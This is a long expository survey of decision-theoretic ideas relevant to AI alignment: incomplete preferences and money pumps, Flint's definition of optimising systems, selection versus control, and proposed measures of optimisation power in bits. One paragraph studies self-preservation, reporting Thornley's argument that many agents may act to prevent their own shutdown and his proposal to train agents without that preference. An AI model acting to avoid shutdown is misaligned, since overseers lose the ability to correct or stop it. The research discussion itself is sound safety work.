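| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. If the two swaps are equally common, they would both gain by agreeing in advance to give up these vetoes.

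If one swap is offered more often than the other, David and John can use chance to make the agreement fair. Suppose they start with mushroom on 20 per cent of evenings and anchovy on 80 per cent, and each evening they are offered one swap, to anchovy if they have mushroom or to pepperoni if they have anchovy. With the vetoes in place, David averages 2.6 and John 1.2. If both always gave up their vetoes, David would drop to 2.2. So John always gives his up, but David does so on only a quarter of the evenings that start with anchovy, chosen at random. They now end up with anchovy on 80 per cent of evenings, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other 20 per cent. David averages 2.8 and John 1.4.

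Wentworth and Lorell argue that some contract like this is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Without such a trio, a utility function already fits the agent's preferences. So an agent that can bind itself has a reason to become a utility maximiser. They present this as a sketch and note that it assumes the subagents agree about which offers are likely.

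Thornley attributed the problem to the veto. If the committee can see that an offer of pepperoni will follow the anchovy, it can accept the anchovy for that reason and needs no contract. If it can't see this, it won't know that refusing the anchovy means missing the pepperoni, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

That still leaves bargains across many evenings, when no single evening includes both swaps. Someone would have to arrange these beforehand, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process might. Thornley accepts that this could happen but says it depends on which offers the designer expects. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses the egg over the album with probability p. Half the time, choosing the album would have led to an offer of a better egg, and half the time choosing the egg would have led to an offer of a better album. The agent's chance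 of missing out is

0.5·p + 0.5·(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so the designer can't reduce it by giving the agent a firm preference.

Sami Petersen made the case for incomplete preferences more formal in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps, and he gives conditions under which it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. A critic objected that this agent just completes its preferences at the start, since it behaves like a utility maximiser once it has chosen a plan. Petersen replied that the difference shows up in other choices. Suppose the agent takes the album when it could have had the egg plus $1. If it were indifferent between those two, it would have to prefer the album to the plain egg and would never choose the plain egg over the album, whereas an agent with a gap in its preferences might choose the plain egg.

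### Agents who care how they got there

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, raises a problem that remains even if preferences are complete. He wants a reason to maximise expected utility that applies whatever you care about. But a money pump has to offer the same outcome at different points in a sequence, which may be impossible if outcomes include everything that matters to the agent. If a diner cares how she got her pizza, a mushroom pizza after three swaps is a different outcome from a mushroom pizza after none. Similarly, if someone cares whether prizes were allocated fairly, it is unclear what it would mean to put the same outcome into an arbitrary lottery.

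Schwarz suggests a repair that uses an agent who cares only about money. If a decision rule leads this agent into an avoidable loss of money, it is a bad rule for her, so it can't be the correct rule for everyone. Philosophers already reason this way about Newcomb's problem, where the chooser is assumed to want only money. The repair eliminates many rivals to expected utility, but another rule might agree with expected utility about money and differ elsewhere. Schwarz thinks expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that passes the test, but says many details are still missing.

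### Doing without completeness

The game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes him and replaces the single utility function with a family of them, usually an infinite one. On the usual reading, the agent prefers one option to another when every function in the family ranks it higher. For the woman with the egg and the album, some functions would rank the egg well above the album and others would do the reverse, but all of them would assign higher utility to having an extra dollar.

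People who collect data for training AI often rule out gaps in raters' preferences without meaning to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises making human raters choose between two answers without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. This can make a rational rater seem to be making mistakes.

Thornley wants to train AI systems to have gaps in their preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out assumptions under which many agents seem likely to favour preventing their own shutdown, because they expect to achieve more by staying on. Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one, and so would not spend resources to avoid being switched off. He and his co-authors reported in 2025 that a training method for this worked well on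 simple agents.

Gaps in preferences don't make every choice acceptable. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and someone adds $1 to the left box. The left box then gives the woman an even chance of the egg plus $1 or the album plus $1, and the right box gives her the same chances without the dollar. Tomi Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) that she must prefer the left box, although she might seem free to take either because she has no preference between their actual contents, however the coin landed.

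Incomplete preferences are much harder to test for than complete ones. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) show that checking whether someone's choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard and may even require infinitely many observations. They developed tools for testing this with limited data and used them to compare complete and incomplete preference models on three existing choice experiments. If the woman takes the egg over the album on Monday and the album over the egg plus $1 on Tuesday, she contradicts any fixed utility function that values the extra dollar, but an observer who allows for incomplete preferences learns only that hers may be incomplete.

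## Optimisation as reliable movement towards a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint defines optimisation by where a system ends up, without referring to choices or preferences. By his definition, an optimising system tends to move into a certain set of states from any starting state in a larger set, and keeps tending towards the same states when something disturbs it. The states it moves towards are its target set, and the states it can start from are its basin of attraction. Both lie within its configuration space, which contains every state the system could be in.

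Flint applies this to whole physical systems. For example, suppose a team of builders is sealed in a chamber with bricks, a blueprint, food, beds, a power supply and a good reason to finish the job. The contents of the chamber then tend towards a state in which the house in the blueprint is standing. If someone pulls down a wall, the builders rebuild it. The builders and the bricks count as one system, so it isn't necessary to identify which part is doing the optimising.

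Flint says that his notion is very close to that of an attractor, which is what mathematicians who study how systems change over time call a set that draws a system in. One reviewer complained that the words about disturbances are redundant, because a system that is still in the basin after a disturbance will, by definition, still head for the target. That is true, but the words do point to the practical question of which disturbances a system can withstand.

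### A program for the square root of two

Flint's first example is a short computer program that finds √2 by minimising (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. It starts with an estimate of x = 1 and repeatedly replaces x with

x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2).

Here 4x(x² − 2) is the slope of the function at x, so each replacement is a small step downhill. The first step takes the estimate from 1 to 1.004 and the second to about 1.008. The program stops when the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in magnitude, which takes about 1,300 steps and leaves the estimate within a billionth of √2.

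If someone interrupts the program halfway and overwrites the estimate with 10, the next step takes it to 6.08, the one after that to 5.23, and it keeps falling until it reaches √2. Few programs can recover from this kind of interference. If you overwrite a variable that a web server is using to answer a request, the server will probably crash or send the wrong page.

The program does not reach √2 from every first guess, although Flint writes that the guess can be any number. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once with the wrong answer. An estimate of −1 moves to −1.004 and ends at −√2. At large numbers the slope is so steep that the program overshoots. From 20 it jumps to −11.84 and then settles on −√2, and from anything above about 22.4 each jump lands further from zero than the last. The basin therefore has edges, as Flint says all basins do, and he says that a system "dies"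 when it crosses one.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

The robustness of an optimising system depends on how many aspects of it we can disturb, and how severely, before it stops moving towards its target. The ball in the valley still reaches the bottom after a push, but not if it is reshaped into a cube or a barrier blocks its way. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target is the same, but the barrier no longer stops the ball, because the robot lifts it over. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, with more of it in the valley with the robot than in the valley without.

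The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Hardly any microscopic change will stop a ball from rolling downhill, but a single flipped bit in the robot's memory might disable the robot, or even reverse the sign of a calculation so that the robot carries the ball to the highest point it can find.

That last change illustrates what Flint calls retargetability, which is how easily a microscopic change can give a system a new target that it moves towards just as well. The square-root program is retargetable too, because changing the 2 in its formula to a 3 makes it find √3. No such change will send a lone ball to a different place. A heating system with a thermostat is easy to retarget by turning the dial or making its thermometer read too low, but tampering with the heater is more likely to break it. Flint suggests that retargetability may be related to what we mean by an agent.

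Flint uses "duality" to mean how far we can separate the part of a system that optimises from the part it acts on. When a robot moves a vase, the division is clear. If we knock the vase about, the robot will adjust, but a small change to the robot may stop the whole process. Other systems do not divide like this. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, had asked whether a man's liver is an optimiser of his income, since he would earn nothing without it. Flint thinks the question has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The man and the economy around him form an optimising system, and his liver is one of the parts it needs.

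### Billiard balls, satellites and other hard cases

Billiard balls rolling around a table eventually stop, but Flint does not count them as an optimising system, because moving one ball a few inches makes them all come to rest in different places. This is right if the target is a particular arrangement of balls, but the balls do qualify if the target is "every ball at rest". Friction stops them however we nudge them, and motionless states are a tiny part of all the combinations of position and speed. One reader proposed the target "every ball in a pocket", since without friction the balls would almost always keep bouncing until they had all dropped in. Friction would then be an outside disturbance that usually keeps the balls from reaching the target.

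A satellite raises the same difficulty. Flint does not count a satellite as an optimising system because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it does not return to the old one. But thin air slows satellites in a wide range of low orbits until they fall, so they tend towards being burnt wreckage on the ground. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course tends to return to its original orbit, and the air is then a disturbance. We need to specify the target and what belongs to the system before we can say whether something is an optimising system.

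A tree easily meets Flint's definition of an optimising system. He imagines a sealed box, 100 metres on each side, containing soil, air and one tree. Nearly all the possible arrangements of the atoms in the box would be a haze of gas. But whether the box starts with a seed, a sapling or a tree that has lost a branch, it moves towards the tiny fraction of arrangements that contain a full-grown tree. A tree cut off at the base can sprout a new trunk, and Flint thought that no machine of the time could recover from comparable damage. The tree has almost no duality, meaning that it can barely be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Natural selection explains where the seed came from but does not make this particular tree grow, and the DNA can do nothing without the cells around it. To change the tree's target, for example to leaves of another shape, someone would have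 to change the DNA in all its cells at once.

Filan used a bottle cap as a counterexample to earlier definitions of optimisation. A cap keeps water in a small region when it could have gone anywhere, yet nobody would call it an optimiser. Flint replies that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A reader objected that we could choose a larger basin that includes water outside the bottle. The bottle still wouldn't qualify, because water outside it has no tendency to go back in. If the cap let molecules in but not out, the water in a sealed room would gradually collect in the bottle, and the system would count as an optimising system under Flint's definition.

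A metal bar is a more awkward case. If you heat one end and leave the bar alone, its temperature evens out, and the same happens if you heat it again. The bar still conducts heat if you drill a hole in it, whereas a small hole in a computer can disable the AI running on it. In *Defining optimization*, the Dovetail group accepts that systems with attractors are optimisers, however simple they are. This is consistent, but it means that calling something an optimising system gives us no reason to be impressed by it or afraid of it.

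### How small is the target?

The definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin, but we can make the basin as large as we like by changing the description of the system. Suppose we add ten switches to the description, and a rule that resets them all to "off" after every step. Each switch can start on or off, so the basin becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times larger, while the target set stays the same size. The system now looks like a far more powerful optimiser, although the switches don't affect what it does.

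The reader who raised this objection suggested always using the simplest adequate description, but doubted that this would settle the matter, since people can disagree about which description is simplest. Flint requires the states to be physical, which helps a little because it excludes switches that exist only on paper. This requirement does not exclude a physical computer that clears a large block of its memory at every step. Such a computer has an enormous basin and a tiny target set, even though clearing memory is a trivial operation.

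We also need to decide how to measure size. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that a small interval around √2 contains as many numbers as there are positive numbers, so neither set is smaller by count. If we compare lengths instead, the interval in which the square-root program stops is about a billionth of a unit long, and its basin includes every number between 0 and about 15.8. But on a logarithmic scale the basin is infinitely long, because the logarithm falls without limit as a number approaches 0.

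Even with a finite number of states, a target set that leaves out just one state of the basin is strictly smaller than the basin, but it would be odd to call movement into that set optimisation. Flint agreed in discussion that the degree of optimisation should depend on the relative sizes of the target set and the basin, so that a rock alone in a box scores zero. Yudkowsky had already proposed a measure in bits, but it is based on how improbable the result is, not on how well the system recovers from disturbances. Another way to measure the degree of optimisation is to assign probabilities to a system's possible paths.

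### Where the disorder goes

The second law of thermodynamics seems to rule out optimising systems altogether, because the entropy of a closed system (roughly, its disorder) tends to increase. If we leave the sealed box for long enough, the tree will die and decay until there is only gas. Flint suggests that we either assume that power comes in from outside or require only that the system tends towards its target up to some time T. He doesn't think the problem is serious, since we say that a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that both will eventually crumble.

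These amendments do not deal with a deeper problem. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states of a closed system can never turn into the same exact state. A million possible starting states therefore lead to a million possible end states, without converging. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, its energy becomes heat, and the exact motion of the atoms in the ground depends on where the ball started. The many starting points lead to one end point only if we track the ball and ignore the atoms.

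Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, concludes that a system can reduce the entropy only of a part of itself, and describes three ways to do so. The simplest is to release heat into the surroundings, as the ball does. Another is to store the disorder in a memory. Physicists illustrate this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a door between the two halves of a box of gas and lets particles pass only from left to right. Once all the particles are on the right, it is impossible to tell from the gas alone which side each one started on. Since the laws of physics are reversible, that information must still exist, so it has to be in the demon's memory. It takes up one bit per particle if each was equally likely to start on either side.

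The remaining way is to use information the demon already has. Suppose there is one particle, and the demon has a correct record of which side it is on. The particle's position and the record each have one bit of entropy, but they always match, so together they have only one bit. The demon can use the record to move the particle to the right side if it isn't already there. The particle's position then has no entropy and the record still has one bit, so the total is unchanged.

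So whether the metal bar counts as an optimising system depends on how we describe it. If we describe it by the temperature at each point, an even temperature is one pattern out of a vast number, so the target is a tiny part of the basin. But if we describe it atom by atom, nearly all the ways of sharing out the energy look even, so the target nearly fills the basin. Flint uses the second kind of description for the universe as a whole, which is slowly heading for an even haze, and calls it at most an extremely weak optimising system, while a reader who preferred the first kind called it an extremely powerful one.

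### A one-step solver and a restless traveller

Some of what people ordinarily call optimisation does not involve moving towards anything. To minimise (x² − 2)², a program could set the slope to zero, solve 4x(x² − 2) = 0 by algebra to get 0, √2 and −√2, compare the function's values at these points, and return the positive minimiser, √2. The program does not gradually improve an estimate, and if someone corrupts a line of the working, the error carries through to the answer.

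Flint conceded that this counts as optimisation in the usual sense and that his definition doesn't capture why. He said he was mainly interested in processes that correct their own errors, which he considers central to AI and agency. Another reader suggested that the solver fits the definition because its output memory could start with any contents and would end up containing √2, but by that reasoning a program that always prints 7 is also an optimising system.

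The traveller poses a different problem because she isn't aiming at any set of states. She wants to go as fast as possible, and whatever speed she reaches, she will try to go faster. Flint noticed something similar about people who want money, since a bank balance has no upper limit. We could replace the target set with a ranking of states and say that an optimising system moves up the ranking. *Order-theoretic optimization* starts from a complete and transitive ranking of this kind.

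But we have to choose the ranking carefully. If we rank states by their entropy, every closed system moves up the ranking, and if we rank them by how closely they match whatever happened, any single run looks like a success. *Defining optimization* compares this to the fact that any series of choices fits some utility function. A target set partly avoids this problem because the system has to reach the same set from many starting points, and a ranking needs a similar requirement.

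### Selection and control

The solver is hard to fit in partly because people use "optimisation" for two kinds of process, which Abram Demski called selection and control in *Selection vs Control* (2019). His example of selection is simulated annealing, a method in which a computer repeatedly constructs and scores possible solutions before returning one. The computer can try any candidate, trying one does not stop it from trying the others, and only the final output matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which gets one flight, and each turn affects which turns it can make later.

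A selection process's performance is fairly easy to measure, since we can compare its output with a candidate picked at random. To measure the missile's performance, we have to decide what would have happened otherwise, and there is no obvious answer.

Demski acknowledges that the boundary between selection and control is blurred. A gambler who chooses repeatedly between slot machines with fixed odds always has every machine available, as in selection, but he spends money on every pull, so Demski classes this as control. A chess program uses selection for control, because it examines many possible moves but can play each game only once. Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

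Control does not require search. To heat a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F, you can leave the heater on until the water is warm enough, without comparing heating schedules. Demski thought someone might invent a measure of control that gave bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a high one. Flint's definition, published the following year, separates the two because a room with a thermostat returns to its set temperature after someone opens a window, but spilled water does not return to a capped bottle.

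So Flint's definition fits control better than selection. It concerns what happens to a physical system, whether or not anything inside the system compares alternatives. A selection process can satisfy the definition too, but only because the computer that runs it reliably ends up with a good answer in its memory. A navigation program with an old map can succeed at selection by finding the shortest route on the map, yet fail at control because the route leads the driver to a bridge that no longer exists. Expected-utility theory judges a choice by the standard of selection, comparing the options using the agent's own probabilities.

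### Gambles and predictions

Suppose a rescue robot can reach an injured climber along a ridge or through a valley. The ridge is quicker, but the robot might fall there and never arrive. The valley is slow and safe. As with the walker's umbrella, the better choice depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility, not just on how they rank.

Flint's definition cannot settle this. If the target is "robot beside the climber", the robot reaches it more reliably by the valley route, but the definition gives no way to judge whether the time saved is worth the risk. It also leaves out the robot's beliefs. A robot that takes the valley because it wrongly thinks the ridge has collapsed reaches the climber just as reliably as one that takes it after weighing the risks correctly.

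If the robot and the mountain together form an optimising system with this target, we can expect the robot to reach the climber from other starting points in the basin, and to find a way round if rocks block the path. We could not expect this just from knowing that the robot maximises expected utility, because it might be badly wrong about the mountain. But Flint's definition includes the tendency to reach the target, so we need evidence of that tendency before we can call the robot and the mountain an optimising system. One successful rescue would not be enough. Ten rescues from different sides of the mountain and in different weather would be good evidence about an eleventh in similar conditions, but not about how bad a storm the robot could survive.

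## Measuring optimisation in bits

Flint's definition describes where a system tends to go, but does not measure how much it achieves by getting there. A rescue robot that reaches its climber nine times out of ten is more impressive if she is on a remote ledge than if anything that falls off the ridge rolls to a stop beside her. To tell these cases apart, we have to compare the result with what would have happened anyway.

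In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure that needs only a ranking of the outcomes and their probabilities in the absence of optimisation, which later writers call the default distribution. The optimisation power of an outcome x is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(the default outcome is at least as good as x).

Each extra bit halves this probability. The second best of eight equally likely outcomes is worth 2 bits, because the default does at least as well two times in eight. If you toss three coins and want heads, three heads are worth 3 bits, but two heads are worth 1 bit, since half of the possible results have two or more heads. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because the probabilities are often tiny. For example, you would need far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

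He also took the number of bits as a measure of how much an outcome would surprise someone who believed there was no optimiser, and concluded that highly optimised outcomes are strong evidence of optimisers. One reader thought this repeated a common mistake about statistical significance. Without an optimiser, a result of 10 bits or more has a 1 in 1,024 chance. But if any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of exactly 10 bits is evidence that there wasn't one. The bits measure how good an outcome is relative to the default, but to treat them as evidence of an optimiser, we also need to know what an optimiser would probably have done.

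### When the order reverses

An action can have several possible outcomes, so we need a way to score gambles. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel average the bits over the outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability under the action. In a follow-up that year, they describe a case where this goes wrong, with three outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, each with a default probability of 1/3.

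Suppose a cook's soup can turn out burnt, decent or superb, and the default is that she leaves the pot to her apprentice. She could instead follow the recipe, which always gives decent soup, or improvise, which gives superb soup half the time and burnt soup the other half.

| | Burnt (0) | Decent (3) | Superb (4) | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the recipe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.58 |
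| Leave it to the apprentice | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Improvise | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.79 |

Burnt soup is worth 0 bits, because the apprentice always does at least as well. Decent soup is worth 0.58 bits and superb soup 1.58. The recipe gets 0.58 bits, and improvising gets half of 1.58, or 0.79. By expected utility, the recipe is best, doing nothing is second and improvising is worst, but in bits the order is reversed.

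Bits space the outcomes differently from the cook's own scale. Decent soup is three quarters of the way from burnt to superb on her scale, but only 37 per cent of the way in bits. Someone who maximised average bits would still be an expected-utility maximiser, but with a different utility function, which would depend on the apprentice's results. If he burned the soup half the time and made superb soup 45 per cent of the time, the recipe would score 1 bit and improvising would average 0.58, even though the cook's tastes and her two options had not changed.

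MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to include utilities in the measure. They measured each outcome's utility from the worst outcome, and replaced the default probability of doing at least as well with the share of the default's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good. All of the apprentice's expected utility comes from decent or superb soup, so decent soup now scores 0 bits. Superb soup scores 0.81, and improvising still beats the recipe. The score also depends on outcomes that never happen. If we add a poisonous soup with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring, the recipe's score rises from 0 to 0.58. An impossible disaster moves scores back towards Yudkowsky's original measure, not towards zero as they thought.

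Yudkowsky had mentioned another approach in 2008. If we know the utilities and the likely consequences, we can measure how unlikely a randomly chosen plan is to have an expected utility at least as high as the plan in question. If the cook's three options are the only plans and have equal weight, the recipe scores 1.58 bits, the apprentice 0.58 and improvising 0. These scores always rank plans in the same order as expected utility, because they are based on that ranking. But we now need a weight for every plan. If we list twenty ways of improvising instead of one, and still weight all plans equally, the recipe's score rises to 4.5 bits. Vanessa Kosoy later based a measure of goal-directedness on a similar comparison between policies.

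### Six conditions

After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure. It should take a default distribution, the distribution that results from an action, and a utility function, and return a score that meets six conditions:

- A small change in any of the three inputs changes the score only slightly.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
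- Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- An action with the same expected utility as the default scores zero.
- An action with a higher expected utility than another scores higher.
- If an agent picks between two actions at random, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by their chances.

The conditions about multiplying and adding are needed because an agent's preferences determine her utilities only up to these changes. These conditions alone rule out some natural measures. In 2012 Alex Altair, an alignment researcher, tentatively suggested a measure based on how fast expected utility grows relative to its current level. The closest equivalent here is the gain in expected utility divided by the default's expected utility. The recipe would score 0.29, but only 0.05 if we added 10 to every utility. Wentworth's way of writing expected utility in bits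 fails too, because doubling the utilities doubles the bits.

Yudkowsky's measure meets the conditions about multiplying, adding and random choice but fails the other three. The soup example shows that an action with higher expected utility can score lower, and that the default doesn't score zero. The score can also jump. If the cook slowly comes to like burnt soup, so that its utility rises from 0 to 3, decent soup stays at 0.58 bits until the two are tied, and then drops to 0 because every outcome is now at least as good as decent soup.

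Can any measure meet all six? If we set aside utility functions that are the same for every outcome, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's result is that such a measure always has the form

OP = c · (EU(action) − EU(default)),

where c is positive and may depend on the default and the utility function, but not on the action. By the condition about random choice, the measure gives each outcome a number, and an action's score is the average of these numbers. Because higher expected utility means a higher score, the numbers order all lotteries just as the utilities do. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem they must then equal c·u + d for some c and d. The default has to score zero, which determines d.

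So the score is expected utility with a new zero and unit. If c is one divided by the gap between the best and worst utilities, the recipe scores 0.17 and improvising scores −0.08. A reader suggested using the standard deviation of the default's utility as the unit instead, which gives 0.39 and −0.20. Changing c doesn't change how the actions compare, as long as the default and the utilities stay the same.

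MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had hoped for a measure like Claude Shannon's measure of information, which is calculated from probabilities but reveals much that is hard to see in the probabilities themselves. They regard their result as moderately strong evidence that no measure meeting all six conditions will do this for utility. The evidence isn't conclusive, because c might depend on the default in some informative way.

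### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested giving up the condition about random choice. His idea is to ask how much the default distribution would have to change to produce a result at least as good. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p‖r) = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x)/r(x)).

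Here p is the default distribution and r is a changed one. If an action raises expected utility, its score is the smallest D(p‖r) over all r with at least the action's expected utility. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, with a magnitude equal to the smallest change to the action's own distribution that would restore the default's expected utility.

The recipe rules out burnt and superb soup completely, which is an infinite change by this formula. But the cook could have had the same expected utility of 3 with a much smaller change. The smallest that does as well as the recipe gives a 1/6 chance of burnt soup, 1/3 of decent and 1/2 of superb. Its divergence from the default is 0.14 bits, so the recipe scores 0.14 bits, and the rest of the recipe's change counts as wasted. Improvising scores −0.02 bits, because raising its chance of superb soup from 1/2 to 7/12 would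 make it as good as the default. The apprentice scores 0. The ranking now matches expected utility, as it always does on this measure.

However, single outcomes no longer have scores from which to work out an action's score. Another problem is that the cook's score would be infinite if she could make superb soup every time, because only certainty can match her expected utility of 4 and the default gives the other soups some chance. At an expected utility of 3.99, her score is already 4.2 bits, while Yudkowsky's measure gives only 1.58 bits for certain success. A machine that never fails to sort a deck of cards would also score infinity, so we couldn't say that it had achieved more than the cook. Reversing the roles of the two distributions would bring her score down to 1.58 bits, but then an action that was certain to burn the soup would score minus infinity.

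### Is an ordering enough?

Altair came to doubt that a measure of optimisation should involve utilities. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he says that optimisation is just a system's state moving up an ordering, and that agents need utilities because they choose between gambles. A ranking of the outcomes isn't enough to settle such a choice, as in the umbrella example. Gradient descent, which found √2 by repeated steps downhill, doesn't choose between gambles, and neither does natural selection, in which random mutations appear and some of their carriers die.

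Altair works with deterministic systems, where each state leads to exactly one next state, so there are no gambles to average over and the cook's problem can't arise. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) objects that we rarely know enough about a real environment to treat it as deterministic. Suppose one agent reaches the best state half the time and the third best otherwise, while another reaches the second best nine times in ten and the fourth best otherwise. The ordering doesn't tell us which has optimised more, though it does settle some other comparisons. If the second agent reached the second best state only half the time and the fourth best otherwise, the first agent would have done better however large the gaps in value between states.

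Measuring optimisation over time is difficult even when chance plays no part. A system might reach an excellent state on Monday and slide back to a mediocre one by Friday. We can't average its week using only an ordering, because an ordering doesn't measure how much better one state is than another. Altair replied that he never combines states along the way, because once we know how good the later state is, the earlier ones no longer matter. If an agent values remembering Monday, its memory is part of Friday's state. Someone still has to choose Friday as the time to evaluate the system.

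We could turn the ordering into numbers by giving each state its value in bits, and then add and average those. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that the best optimiser is then whichever agent collects the highest expected reward, so the ordering alone no longer determines which optimiser is best. The soup example shows that rewards based on the default can favour a gamble that the agent herself would turn down. An ordering is enough to recognise that a system is moving upwards, but to compare agents who take risks, we need to know how far apart the outcomes are. Only an agent's own utilities measure those distances in a way that reflects the risks she is willing to take.

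More recent work at Dovetail does use these distances. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define an optimiser by how it changes a default distribution as its power k increases. When k is zero, the distribution is unchanged, and expected value never falls as k grows. In the limit, expected value approaches the best possible, and the outcome is almost certain to be nearly as good as any. If value has no upper limit, then without the near-certainty requirement an optimiser could leave almost all the probability on worthless states and still raise expected value by putting ever smaller probabilities on ever more valuable states.

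One of their examples multiplies each default probability by e^(k·u) and then rescales them to add up to 1. With k = 1, the chances of burnt, decent and superb soup go from a third each to about 1, 27 and 72 per cent. But k is an input to the definition, not a measurement. Doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling k, and the definition also allows an optimiser that jumps straight to the best outcome as soon as k is above zero. Two optimisers with the same k may therefore have achieved very different amounts of optimisation.

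### What would have happened anyway

Nearly all these proposals start from a default distribution that somebody has to supply. The discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the example of a robot that tidies a room. If its builder thinks the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room counts as 11 bits of optimisation. If she had put that chance at one in a million, the same result would have counted as about 20 bits.

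One critic said that finding the right default is "the entire problem". It is easier to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert, and we want the measure to reflect that. But to estimate how likely a taco is by default in each place, we already need to know what makes getting one easy or hard. The critic also imagined two buttons, one that gives you a taco and one that gives you the best possible world. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the bits differ enormously. Yudkowsky accepted that his measure doesn't track effort. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did their work once, while the program had to find good moves in every game.

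The reply was that the default can come from an experiment. The experimenter sets up the messy room with the robot in it and records what happens, then repeats this with the same mess but no robot. The default is then measured instead of being a matter of opinion, though checking a chance of 1 in 2,048 would take thousands of rooms. The method also requires knowing which object to remove.

Demski describes a more basic problem in *Meaning and Agency* (2023), using Yudkowsky's example of a friend who drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city. You can't predict any of her turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. You might measure her optimisation power against a default in which she turns at random at each junction. But you don't believe that default, because you think she knows the way and expect to reach the airport whichever way she turns. To construct the default, you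 have to ignore her competence while keeping everything else you know about the city, so you must already have picked her out as the agent. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector", and concludes that the measure is better for checking an agent you have already found than for finding one.

Demski's own proposal doesn't need the imaginary default. Alice regards Bob as pursuing a goal if, after learning what he chose, she would make the same choice to achieve that goal. This requires only her honest beliefs, including those about Bob. The test gives a yes or no rather than a number of bits, so Demski adds a comparison. Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would still follow Carol's choice after hearing Bob's, but would not still follow Bob's after hearing Carol's.

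A reader found that these comparisons don't always form a ranking. Suppose everyone is guessing how a coin landed. Bob is right three times in four, Carol is right 99 times in 100, and Dan raises his hand exactly when Carol is wrong. Alice follows Bob over Dan and Carol over Bob. But she won't always follow Carol over Dan, because when Dan raises his hand she should guess the opposite of Carol's guess. Another reader asked whether a strong chess player could ever see a weaker one as an agent, since she wouldn't copy his moves. Demski handles this kind of case by judging from the standpoint of someone with less knowledge or less time to think.

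Altair thinks people can imagine a friend's absence well enough, for example by asking what a typical person would have done in her place. He has also suggested a default that doesn't require removing anyone. In *Draft*, he takes the bits a system gains in moving from one state to another and subtracts the average gain over many possible starting states. That average still includes the agent, but this makes little difference if most starting states lead to nothing special.

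Altair's measure and Flint's definition treat a ball rolling into a valley differently. Flint counts the valley and the ball as an optimising system because the ball reaches the valley floor from every point on the slopes. On Altair's measure, a ball released from a typical point scores close to zero because it gains about as much as the average ball. Altair accepts this and holds that optimisation only has meaning relative to some expectation. Flint's definition doesn't need a default to compare against, but it also doesn't measure how much optimisation occurs.

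Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a case in which measuring optimisation by imagining the agent's absence gives the wrong answer, even though we know exactly who the agent is. A good Go player is thinking hard about how to win. She doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is ready to take over if she vanishes or starts to play badly, so her side would be more likely to win without her. If Shin would win 99 times in 100, her victory counts as about 0.01 bits of optimisation, though she is plainly trying to win and good at it. Filan thinks that Flint's definition handles the case better, at least if her opponent is weaker than she is.

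Someone replied that the low score is fair, because if she only wanted her side to win, she should have let Shin play. But she didn't know he was there. The same reply describes a woman who has spent her life in a room with a button. She loves paintings, and everyone outside has given her convincing proof that the button creates them, when it actually destroys them. If we measure her success by what happens outside the room, she looks like a powerful optimiser for destroying paintings. To avoid that conclusion, we have to take into account what she believes the button does.

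## Rewriting expected utility as description length

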